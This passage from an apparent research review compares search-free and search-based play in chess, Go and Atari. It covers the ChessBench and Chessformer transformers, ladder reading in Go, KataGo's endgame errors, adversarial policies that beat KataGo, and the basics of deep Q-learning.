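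The quality of the raw network still matters when search is added. Braun trained a smaller network to copy a larger one, and it trailed the larger one by 176 points when both had 25 searches per move and by 258 when both had 250. Wang and colleagues found that stronger KataGo networks kept a roughly constant lead at every search budget they tried.

More training can partly replace search during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9-by-9 board, ten times as much computation in training made up for about fifteen times less during play, down to a search of a single position. At that rate, matching a 1,600-simulation search without searching would take roughly 500 times as much training, though the rate may well be different in Go. The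 result surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than in training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found similarly regular gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago.

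AlphaZero-style training probably does not make a network as strong as it could be without search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a study of chess networks, points out that the training games come from a player that searches. Without search, the network plays worse and reaches positions that are rare in those games. Clark and Storkey had the same worry about expert games. The study instead rewards the network for winning games it plays without search. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning did this in 2016 and made the network much stronger without search. Yet when Silver, Huang and colleagues used that network in AlphaGo's search, the program played worse than it did with the weaker network trained on human moves. They suggest that human moves gave the search a wider range of promising options, while reinforcement learning had concentrated the probability on a single best move.

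## Chess transformers that play without search

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to see how much of a strong engine's search a network could absorb through supervised learning, which means learning to reproduce known answers. They took the answers from an existing engine, Stockfish 16, whereas AlphaZero-style training takes its targets from searches that the program runs during its own games. Their network played no games in training and received no rewards.

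### The data and the network

The positions came from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023. After removing duplicates, Ruoss and colleagues had about 530 million positions. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion action-values, about 29 per position. The training does not use the moves that the players chose. The dataset is public under the name ChessBench.

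Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted these scores to win percentages with a formula that Lichess uses:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and three pawns become 75%. Any forced mate that Stockfish finds becomes 100%, whether it takes two moves or twenty, and this later caused problems.

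The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The largest version has 16 layers and 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network takes as input a position written as 77 characters in a standard notation called FEN, followed by a symbol for one candidate move. It outputs probabilities for 128 equal intervals of win percentage. The average of the intervals, weighted by these probabilities, is the move's expected win percentage, and the program plays the move with the highest one.

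### Which answers teach the most

Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict state-values or Stockfish's preferred move. They compared the three targets using small networks of 9 million parameters, first training each on the same million games, then on the same number of examples. The ratings are relative to the network trained to predict the preferred move.

| Training target | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
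|---|---|---|
| Action-values | +492 | +252 |
| State-values | +257 | +264 |
| Preferred move | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network won the first comparison because each position gives it about 29 training examples, while the other networks get one. With 40 million examples each, its lead over the state-value network disappeared. The preferred-move network came last both times. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because its training data contains less information, since each label identifies Stockfish's first choice but not whether the second choice was almost as good or lost the game. They suspect that training on Stockfish's scores for all the moves would mostly close the gap. AlphaZero's policy has a richer target of this kind because it is trained on the share of search visits each move received.

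The preferred-move network learned most of the rules. Even when the program did not exclude illegal moves, the network's top choice was legal in 99.5% of test positions. Some moves are illegal because they would leave the player's own king in check, so avoiding them takes some sensitivity to the position after the move.

### Could the network have memorised the answers?

Ruoss and colleagues checked whether their network had only memorized Stockfish's answers, which would make its results weak evidence of competence without search. Of the positions in 1,000 games from the month after the training games, 14.7% also appeared in the training set. Most of these were from the opening, where people often repeat popular moves. Memory could help there, but games soon reach positions that were not in the training set.

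Puzzles are a cleaner test of whether the network relies on memorized positions. Ruoss and colleagues used 10,000 puzzles from Lichess and counted one as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4% of them. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training set, so even perfect recall of those positions would explain very little of the score. The network was also trained on about 57 values for every parameter, which leaves little room to store them one by one.

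These figures rule out a lookup table, but they don't show how well the learning carries over to unfamiliar positions. Many new positions closely resemble old ones, and a network can do well by learning which differences matter. Ruoss and colleagues tested a larger change using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game. Their 9-million-parameter network was rated 2054 in ordinary blitz and only 1539 in this variant, mostly against bots. Lichess rates the variant separately, so the exact drop is uncertain. Still, the network seems to have learned a good deal that applies only to positions that arise in ordinary chess.

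### Ratings with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues then ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, with 400 games between each pair of players. In the table, a "policy" player takes the top move from a single forward pass, while a "value" player evaluates the position after each legal move. The tournament rating scale is fixed by setting the largest transformer at 2299, its Lichess rating against bots, so the match between its tournament and Lichess ratings is not additional evidence of its strength.

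| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136M | No | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270M | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
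| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2,935 | 100.0% |

The first Stockfish entry is the transformer's teacher. It is rated 412 points higher, so the Elo formula gives the transformer an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(412/400)) per game against it, or about 8.5 points in a hundred games. The teacher played well below Stockfish's best because it had to search every legal move for the same amount of time, including terrible ones. When Stockfish could divide about the same total time freely among the moves, it rated 224 points higher than the teacher.

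More accurate training values might not have helped much. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish up to ten times as long to produce them, a 9-million-parameter network's puzzle accuracy stayed between 83% and 85%. At that size, the network's ability to learn was probably the limit. Larger networks did better, though going from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 Elo points.

Search-free play was good in absolute terms, but the AlphaZero and Leela entries show that search still adds a lot to an existing network. For AlphaZero, 400 simulations added 693 points to the policy player and 478 to the value player. For Leela, the gains were 566 and 440.

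Differences in puzzle scores did not match differences in ratings. The largest transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its rating was 171 points lower. Leela's policy player had almost the same rating as the transformer even though it solved far fewer puzzles. Puzzles test whether a player can find a winning tactic, but playing a whole game also requires other skills.

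### Does it play like a grandmaster?

Ruoss and colleagues call their network's play "grandmaster level" because of its Lichess blitz rating of 2895, earned in 174 games against humans. A grandmaster must have reached a rating of 2500 with FIDE, the international chess federation, which uses a different scale from Lichess.

A forum post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, questioned the claim on both counts. Lichess does not automatically pair people with bots, so the network's human opponents had chosen to challenge a bot and may not be typical players. The post's author also guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above FIDE ratings, and noted that former world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak was 500 points higher on Lichess. Subtracting those amounts from 2895 gives about 2400 to 2700, which leaves the question open. A commenter who often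 plays on Lichess disagreed, writing that most grandmasters have blitz ratings of only 2600 to 2800 there.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people. The post's author then accepted the claim. The 365-game record is weak evidence because the opponents ranged from beginners to grandmasters. The 6–0 score is better evidence, since a player of equal strength would win six games in a row at most once in 64 attempts. But it comes from an unpublished blitz match against one person. In a slow game the human can think for longer, while the network chooses the same move however much time it has. *Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids the word "grandmaster" for search-free networks, partly because none has a record in slow, classical games.

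Ruoss and colleagues recruited chess masters to study the network's games, and the masters found that tactical mistakes help explain its much lower rating against bots. In most of its losses to bots, a single blunder decided the game. In one game its bishop captured a pawn on h3, and the opponent won the bishop by pushing a pawn to g4. In another, the network strongly favoured a capture that Stockfish rejected, but on the next move its evaluation matched Stockfish's. Search helps prevent such mistakes because it evaluates the later position before the player commits to it.

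The masters also described an aggressive style, with sacrifices that set the opponent difficult problems but are sometimes unsound. Engines usually find the refutation, which people playing quickly often miss.

### Help from Stockfish

The program that earned the 2895 rating combined a network with a check for repeated positions. FEN does not record earlier positions, so the network alone cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had the check give any such move a win percentage of 50. The program still cannot plan several moves ahead to avoid such a draw.

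The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Every forced mate has a value of 100%, and several moves may fall in the highest interval, so the values don't favor the quickest win. In one game the 9-million-parameter version passed over a mate in three for a mate in five. Choosing the longer mate would be harmless if the network carried it out, but it has no memory of its previous choice and can switch from one winning plan to another until it draws or blunders.

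To prevent this, the program checks whether its five best moves all score above 99%. If Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. The "search-free" player therefore uses search to finish some games. Stockfish doesn't help it reach those winning positions, but a rating also depends on converting them into wins, and Ruoss and colleagues report no rating without this help. The help probably matters less against people, who often resign before it is needed.

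According to the forum post, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg was among those who criticised these modelling choices. The post's author thought the problems minor, since the moves that led to a position rarely affect the best move. That is a fair answer about repetition, but the network's indecision shows that accurately predicting who will win isn't always enough to win. The network must also favour moves that make progress. It could do this without search if the value it assigned to a position fell slightly with each extra move to mate.

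### Chessformer

The Leela team responded to DeepMind on its website in February 2024 (Lc0, 2024). It tested its networks without search on 1,000 Lichess puzzles, with an emphasis on difficult ones. Its newest networks solved more of them than DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer, and one network, BT4, did so with its policy alone. The comparison was rough because the team took DeepMind's scores from the published paper rather than running that network on the same puzzles.

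*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison and described the design behind Leela's progress. Leela's earlier networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's, meaning that they repeatedly combined information about each square with information about neighbouring squares. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that these networks did poorly with ideas involving distant squares, such as several pieces lined up on the same target.

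A transformer avoids this because its attention mechanism lets any part of the input draw directly on any other part. Chessformer gives each of the 64 squares its own representation, so any square can draw on any other. A component called Geometric Attention Bias also adjusts the attention between squares according to the position. In one example, it directs the attention of a rook's square to squares a rook's move away, while ordinary attention picks out important pieces. Their combined effect is to direct the square's attention to a pinned knight. The DeepMind transformer receives the board as a line of characters, and nothing in its design indicates which squares share a diagonal, so it has to learn this in training.

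Chessformer chooses a move by scoring every pair of starting and destination squares, with extra scores for pawn promotions. The network has 191 million parameters. It learned from games that Leela had played against itself, predicting how the search divided its visits among moves and who won. Monroe and colleagues then entered it in a tournament without search, again with the largest DeepMind network's rating fixed at 2299.

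| Search-free player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, single pass | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, value lookup | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| DeepMind transformer, 270M | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Leela convolutional, single pass | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela convolutional, value lookup | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

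With a single pass, Chessformer should score about 61% against the DeepMind network while using 1/56 of the computation. The ratings have margins of error of nearly 40 points, so the exact advantage is uncertain. Evaluating every legal move adds another 92 rating points.

The convolutional network is about the same size as Chessformer and nearly 300 points weaker, but part of that gap may come from differences in training. Monroe and colleagues tested the effect of the attention bias alone by comparing much smaller networks trained on the same data. The bias added 83 points over a transformer that used a simple learned label for each square.

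DeepMind's two smaller networks played in both tournaments, and each got nearly the same rating in both, so ratings can be roughly compared across the tables. Chessformer's 2466 with value lookup is almost equal to the 2470 of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network may have made up for not doing a modest search. However, the two have not played each other, and AlphaZero would improve with a larger search.

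T82, the Leela network in DeepMind's tournament, was probably a transformer too. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* lists a T82 network with the same dimensions and 24 attention heads, which only a transformer would have. This would also explain why T82 did so much better than the convolutional network that Monroe and colleagues tested.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* also identifies the Chessformer network as BT4, since the two match in size, design and puzzle score. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) calls BT4's single-pass play grandmaster-level. Its evidence from games against people is a 5–0 win over one player rated above 2100. Someone who wins only 55% of games against an opponent will win five in a row about one time in twenty, so this result does little to distinguish grandmaster strength from master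 strength.

### Training a network for the way it will play

In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (August 2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski trained BT4 further on games it played against itself without search.

The procedure runs 1,024 games at once and draws each move from the network's own probabilities. After a move takes the game from position s to position s′, it calculates

A = (1 − V(s′)) − V(s).

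V runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the score of the player to move. In s′ that player is the opponent, so 1 − V(s′) estimates the score of the player who has just moved. Training makes the move more probable if A is positive, meaning the move turned out better than expected, and less probable if A is negative.

This can go wrong because the network stops trying moves whose probability has fallen close to zero, so it never learns that some of them are good. In a run with no safeguard, the network ended up playing one opening sequence 99.9% of the time. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising.

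After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but playing strength hardly changed. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8, which corresponds to an expected score of 52% against the original. This gain is probably an overestimate, because Miłosz and colleagues selected that version from many.

Most of the newly solved puzzles were ones the original network had nearly solved. In 71% of the positions where the original network had chosen a wrong move, it had ranked the right move second. Training often moved these second-ranked solutions into first place, but it never did so for a solution to which the original network had given a probability below 5%.

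As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same original network directly on puzzle solutions for the same number of steps. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose to 96.8%, the best in the study, but its rating fell by 258 points. The retrained network won 169 games against the original, drew 101 and lost 730.

They attribute the collapse to training on a fixed set of positions instead of those the network reaches in its own games. Using puzzles probably made this worse, because every puzzle has a winning solution and most positions in a real game do not. A network trained only on puzzles gets no practice at choosing a sensible move when there is nothing to win.

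The source of the training targets also matters. In *CHSM8*, released in October, Badanin (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter transformer to predict the moves in 1.07 billion human games, about a hundred times as many games as ChessBench used. After further training on games between stronger players, it reached 1890 on a scale set by a deliberately weakened Stockfish. That scale differs from DeepMind's, but Badanin describes the model as far weaker than the DeepMind transformer. Badanin wanted a model that follows requests for a playing style, not one of maximum strength. Still, the extra games did not make up for the lack of a strong teacher, and the strongest search-free chess networks have all learned from the results of search.

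## Where search-free play fails in chess and Go

A policy network has trouble with positions that take many steps to work out, because it must choose a move after a fixed number of layers, while a search can continue until a forced sequence ends. Leela's BT4 has 15 layers that run one after another. Each layer can compare many squares at once, but the moves in a forced sequence have to be worked out in order, because each one depends on the position that the previous move created. A mate in five takes nine plies, and a mate in ten takes nineteen.

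A network can still get long sequences right if it learns a shortcut, such as a pattern of pieces that nearly always leads to mate. Shortcuts are least reliable when two almost identical positions need different moves because of one distant detail. The network can learn the difference only if its training included enough positions where that detail mattered.

### Longer checkmates

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports how often BT4's policy solved Lichess puzzles that contain a forced mate.

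| Length of mate | Puzzles | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 20,000 | 99.6% |
| 2 moves | 20,000 | 97.0% |
| 3 moves | 20,000 | 89.0% |
| 4 moves | 20,000 | 77.6% |
| 5 moves | 5,000 | 70.7% |

The extra chances for error in a longer solution explain little of BT4's decline on longer mates. BT4 fails on 0.4% of mates in one. If it erred at that rate on every move, it would solve 0.996⁵, or 98%, of mates in five. It actually solves far fewer, so the first move must be harder to find when the mate is longer.

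How much harder longer mates are depends on whether a solution requires only the first move or every move to be right. If only the first move counts, the table shows the chance of finding it. If every move counts, dividing each score by the one above it gives a rough estimate of that chance, because a mate in five becomes a mate in four after the first move. The estimates are about 97% for a mate in two, 92% for three, 87% for four and 91% for five. The rise at the end probably comes from differences between the sets of puzzles. On either reading, BT4 solves seven in ten of the longest mates, so errors become more common as mates get longer, but there is no sharp limit.

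A few of the errors do not depend on how many moves ahead a player must look. In one position, BT4 gave a probability of 35.8% to a pawn capture and only 28.8% to a queen move that was checkmate. Removing one of White's pawns, which seemed to have no part in the mate, raised the queen move to 91.7%. A program that checked each legal move for mate would never make this mistake.

### How a ladder works

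Go has a much longer kind of forced sequence, the ladder, which beginners learn in their first lessons. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. In a ladder, one side chases a group that never has more than two liberties.

The position below comes from xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, a series of tests on a Go forum. It is the lower left corner of a full board, with X for Black and O for White. (The letters skip I, as is usual in Go.)

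```
    A B C D E F G H J
 7  . . . . . . . . .
 6  . . . . . . . . .
 5  . . X O O . . . .
 4  . . X X O X . . .
 3  . . . O X O . . .
 2  . . . X X O . . .
 1  . . . . . . . . .
```

White plays G4, which leaves the black stone on F4 with one liberty, at F5. Black extends to F5 and has two liberties again, F6 and G5. White takes F6, Black extends to G5, White takes H5 and Black extends to G6. The same shape now repeats one point higher and one point to the right. At each turn Black has only one way to escape and White has only one way to continue the chase, so the ladder climbs diagonally towards the upper right corner.

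In xela's first version of the position, White has a stone on R16. When Black reaches R15, that stone takes away a liberty, and White captures the chain on the 45th move of the sequence. In the second version, Black has a stone on Q16 instead. Black's chain connects to it on the 42nd move and gains several liberties. White can no longer capture anything and is left with a line of weak stones. A difference twelve rows away therefore makes G4 White's best move in the first version and a serious mistake in the second.

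A ladder in Go is long but simple to search, because the players have almost no choices along the way. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) used ladders as a counterexample to static evaluation, which means judging a position without playing any moves. It argued that even if a static method could work out a long ladder, playing the moves in a deep, narrow search would be far easier.

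### Giving the network the answer

Some programmers avoided the problem by calculating ladders outside the network and giving it the results as inputs, as in AlphaGo and KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, KataGo's developer, Wu (2019), lists 18 yes-or-no inputs for each point on the board, four of which concern ladders. Three mark stones that a ladder can capture in the current position and in each of the two before it. The fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder.

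KataGo's results without search are not entirely free of search, because the ladder inputs to its network come from a small, exact calculation of future moves. It is hard to tell how much strength this adds. When Wu removed all the Go-specific inputs, along with two minor adjustments to the end of the game, the program's rating in a short training run fell from 1,329 to 1,168. Those ratings come from games with search, and the ladder inputs account for only part of the difference.

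Giving a network the ladder's result as an input also has a drawback. Very occasionally, the right plan is to chase a ladder that doesn't work, because the chase threatens another group on the far side of the board. A network with this input tends to give such a chase a low probability, so the search is slow to find it.

### Learning ladders from experience

Programs without these inputs have to learn ladders from their games. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, tested their AlphaZero-style program throughout its training on 100 ladder positions from games on a server for Go programs. Its handling of ladders fluctuated and got worse for a while each time they reduced the size of the training steps. It still made mistakes late in training, when it was already superhuman. Running 6,400 search simulations per move instead of 1,600 generally helped but did not remove the mistakes.

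Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases. In a post about the same work, Facebook AI (2019) adds that each extra step in a ladder probably needs extra training. It also argues that search has trouble with long sequences because small chances of error compound. A search with a 95% chance of following the correct move at each turn would follow 41 in a row only about 12% of the time. This calculation is rough, since a real search returns to promising lines, but it helps explain how a program can search thousands of positions and still misjudge a ladder.

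*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) found further signs of this weakness in networks' internal activity, which it used to predict which Go terms apply to a position. Of four terms for patterns of stones, "ladder" was by far the hardest to predict. It was easier to predict from a network trained by reinforcement learning than from one trained to imitate human moves, which often played ladders wrongly.

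Go players complained about ladders in Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaGo Zero closely and has no ladder inputs. To investigate, xela tried seven of its networks on the two versions of the position above. The table gives the probability each network assigned to G4 before any search.

| Network | Blocks | G4 when the ladder works | G4 when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
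| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

The first six networks gave G4 almost the same probability in both versions, and only the 40-block network told the two apart. The first six had learned that G4 is a natural move in this shape, but the stone in the far corner hardly affected their output.

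The limited distance that information can travel through a network explains at most part of this failure. Each block contains two convolutions, so it carries information at most two points across the board. Five blocks therefore can't quite carry information from Q16 to G4. Ten blocks easily can, yet the networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks still ignored the stone because they had not learned that it mattered.

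When xela ran the version where the ladder fails with 2,000 simulations of search, the three smallest networks avoided G4, while those with 10, 15 and 20 blocks still played it. The 10-block network's search used only 34 simulations on Black's escape and stopped partway along the ladder, at a position the network evaluated as 79% in White's favour. The medium-sized networks narrowed the search with confident predictions that were not accurate enough to direct it to the right moves.

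These are one person's tests of one ladder, and the two versions differ in several stones. Another forum member suggested moving the black stone one column at a time, to check whether the 40-block network's output depended on the ladder's path or only on who was stronger in that corner. A third found that when Black blocked the ladder from a distance, a slightly later 40-block network still preferred a reply that failed to repair the ladder. Only three of 1.3 million simulations tried the escape that exposed the problem.

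A more careful experiment on a 40-block Leela Zero network used 50 pairs of boards that differed only by a stone blocking the ladder on one board. The network typically gave the ladder move a probability of about 40% when the path was clear and 3% when it was blocked. Much of this difference depended on one of the network's 256 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. Copying that channel's values in the first five blocks from the blocked board to the clear one produced about 80% of the effect of adding the stone.

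The channel reacted to the blocking stone even with no ladder on the board, so it was probably not playing out the chase. The network seems to have learned the shortcut of checking whether the diagonal is clear. It appears to use a separate channel for each of the four diagonal directions, and it judged ladders less well when they had already run unusually short or long distances. This fits the suspicion that networks learn ladders piece by piece. It also shows how a fixed number of layers can judge a ladder that takes dozens of moves to play out, as long as the shortcut works.

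KataGo can misread harder ladders despite its special inputs. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, sunshower posted a position from 2021 in which KataGo chose a losing move after more than 500,000 simulations because it misjudged a ladder several moves later. An older KataGo network read the same ladder correctly. Wu replied that the program was misreading a deep tactic that broke the ladder. This is only one example, but it suggests that more training can introduce mistakes as well as remove them.

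### KataGo against perfect play

In most Go positions nobody knows the best move for certain, which makes it hard to count a program's mistakes. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, avoided this problem by using endgame puzzles in which the remaining fights don't affect one another, so an exact solver can analyse each fight separately and combine the results. In the starting puzzles White is to play and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single mistake loses the game.

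They compared KataGo's moves with the solver's, first using a strong network alone and then adding 100 simulations of search.

| Positions | Number | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Same puzzles with the fights clearly separated | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played endings | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

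The last two sets are much easier because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves. The hard puzzles have only one or two, and the network without search was wrong on them about 40% of the time. There are so few hard puzzles that each one changes the score by 4.5 percentage points, but search helped on all four sets.

As Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 to 102,400 simulations, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 simulations but switched to a losing one in a longer search. In another, it never settled on the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 simulations, and nearly all its later simulations explored a losing move.

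The network's evaluations caused these failures. In the first puzzle, KataGo gave high winning chances to both winning and losing moves, so examining more positions did not help it choose between them. Husna and Müller found that the network had not learned the correct relative values of certain similar-looking moves and often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less.

Husna and Müller report that Haque and colleagues compared Leela Chess Zero with perfect endgame play. More training and deeper search both helped a great deal, but in some positions the network alone suggested the right move and a small search switched to a wrong one. Even with a deep search, the strongest network could not correctly play some endings with only five pieces.

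### An attack that a little search stops

People composed the puzzles, but researchers can also find KataGo's weaknesses automatically by training an adversarial policy. This is a program trained to beat one particular opponent, whether or not it plays well against others. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained several against KataGo, and the first kind they found exploits the way KataGo ends its games.

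A game of Go ends when both players pass. According to *Pass attack*, the adversary secures one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo could easily capture those stones and win by a wide margin, but it passes first, and the adversary then passes too. Under the usual rules for computer Go, KataGo gets no points for areas that still contain enemy stones, so the adversary wins with its corner.

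This worked in 99% of games against KataGo's network without search. Two people would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and count the game as KataGo's win, so the attack shows little about how well KataGo plays ordinary Go. It does show that the network fails to anticipate a very short sequence, since the damage comes from the opponent's next move. With eight simulations per move, KataGo still lost 87.8% of games, but only to an adversary that could reproduce its search exactly. The attack stopped working against searches larger than about eight simulations.

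### An attack that survives search

Wang and colleagues then blocked the passing mistake and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and slowly fills its liberties. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it can no longer be saved, and the capture decides the game. Husna and Müller cite a success rate above 97% against KataGo with some search. The attack also works against other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

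The length of the trap helps explain why search doesn't prevent it. In one game that FAR AI describes on its page *Vision transformer*, the ring was doomed by move 283 and came off the board at move 335. A search that stops anywhere in those 52 moves relies on the network's incorrect evaluation of the position, so it isn't directed toward moves that would save the ring. One unconfirmed hypothesis is that the network estimates a group's safety by adding up local evidence along its stones, and in a ring it counts the same evidence more than once.

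Adding search therefore helps distinguish two kinds of failure. If a few simulations remove a mistake, as with the passing attack, the network lacked information available a few moves ahead. If the mistake persists under a large search, the main fault is in what the network has learned, which the search also relies on. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a search that followed every line to the end of the game would need no evaluation and would make neither kind of mistake. No real search of a full game of Go comes close to that.

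### Attempts at a defence

One possible cause of the vulnerability was the convolutional network, which all the vulnerable programs used. To test this, the FAR AI team trained a Go program with a transformer instead. They estimated that its strength at 32,768 simulations per move was close to that of the best professionals. The original adversary, with no further training, beat it in only 2.5% of games at 512 simulations.

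After further training against the new transformer program, the adversary won 78% of games, even though the program ran 65,536 simulations per move. Before that training, the transformer had looked like a partial success. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, also beat the program at that search level by building the same kind of trap himself. Since the transformer has the same weakness, convolutions are not the root of the problem.

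In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues got better results by mixing the two designs. They trained a purely convolutional network and a mixed one on a million games by strong human players. Each then played 720 games against the ring-building adversary, starting from positions where the ring already existed. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%.

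The mixed network also improved on ladders. Ju and colleagues trained a small additional output to predict from each network's internal activity whether a ladder would succeed. It was right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one. Uncertain answers counted as wrong, so these figures understate how often the output favored the correct answer. Even so, failing on one ladder in five is a high rate for a skill that people learn as beginners.

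The 24% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of safety because the adversary had learned to beat KataGo, not this network. FAR AI's transformer resisted the original adversary even better but still lost most of its games once the adversary could adapt to it. Ju and colleagues' network has not yet passed a test against an adversary that can adapt to it.

KataGo's developers have addressed some other weaknesses more directly. For example, they added positions containing a complicated opening pattern called the flying dagger to the training data. FAR AI's transformer, which had no such training, misplayed that pattern and lost a game to the professional Ryan Li. Developers can make this kind of repair only after someone finds the weakness. In December 2025, three years after the first attacks, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed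 both ladders and adversarial policies among the known flaws of AlphaZero-style programs.

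## Model-free agents on Atari and the hard-exploration games

Agents that learn Atari games are harder for a defender of the premise to explain away than search-free chess networks, whose strength the defender can credit to the search in their training. Researchers use several dozen games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, as a standard test of reinforcement learning. The agent receives the picture on the screen and the changes in the score. It is not given the rules it would need to search, or an engine to copy, and a model-free agent does not learn a world model either. It learns from a very large amount of practice.

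### How deep Q-learning works

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, in 2013 and published a fuller version in 2015. Its input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. A single screen would not show which way a ball is moving. The network outputs an action-value for each of the joystick actions, of which there are at most 18. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally takes a random one to keep trying alternatives. It holds each action for four frames, so it makes 15 decisions per second of play.

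After each decision the agent stores what happened as a transition (s, a, r, s′): the screens before, the action, the reward and the screens after. To learn from a transition, it computes a target for Q(s, a):

target = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

This is the Bellman target, named after Richard Bellman. An action should be worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. The discount factor γ, often 0.99, reduces a reward's weight slightly for each decision it is delayed. If the game ends at s′, the target is just r.

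In Pong, a player scores a point by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle. Suppose the network values moving the paddle up at 0.40, the agent makes that move, and neither player scores, so r = 0. For the next screens, the network values moving up at 0.50, staying still at 0.60 and moving down at 0.20. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594, so the old estimate was 0.194 too low. In a table of values, a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the entry from 0.40 to about 0.419. Training a network instead adjusts its weights to bring the output closer to 0.594, which also changes the values of similar screens.

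Repeated updates spread the value of a reward to earlier states. Suppose the agent returns the ball (A), the ball crosses the court (B), and it is about to pass the opponent (C), after which the agent gets a point. All values start at 0. To keep the numbers simple, assume that each update moves the value all the way to its target, that later points don't count, and that the agent updates the values in the order A, B, C.

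| | Value at A | Value at B | Value at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After two passes | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| After three passes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

The agent now assigns a high value to returning the ball, although it never predicted a screen. The s′ in each target is a screen that the console had already displayed. During play, the agent estimates each action's value from the current screens and picks the action with the highest, without computing any targets.

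A replay buffer and a target network made this stable enough to work with a large network. The replay buffer holds about the last million transitions, and training uses small random batches from it. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so learning from them in order would bias the network towards recent events. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, switching replay off made DQN much worse. The target network is a copy of the main network that computes the maximum in the target and is updated only at long intervals. Without it, every update to the main network would also shift the targets it is trained to match.

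### DQN's results and what came next

Scores in different games have nothing in common, so researchers usually convert them to a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues reported DQN's results on 49 Atari games. They trained a separate network for each game but used the same settings for all of them. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%, DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the games.

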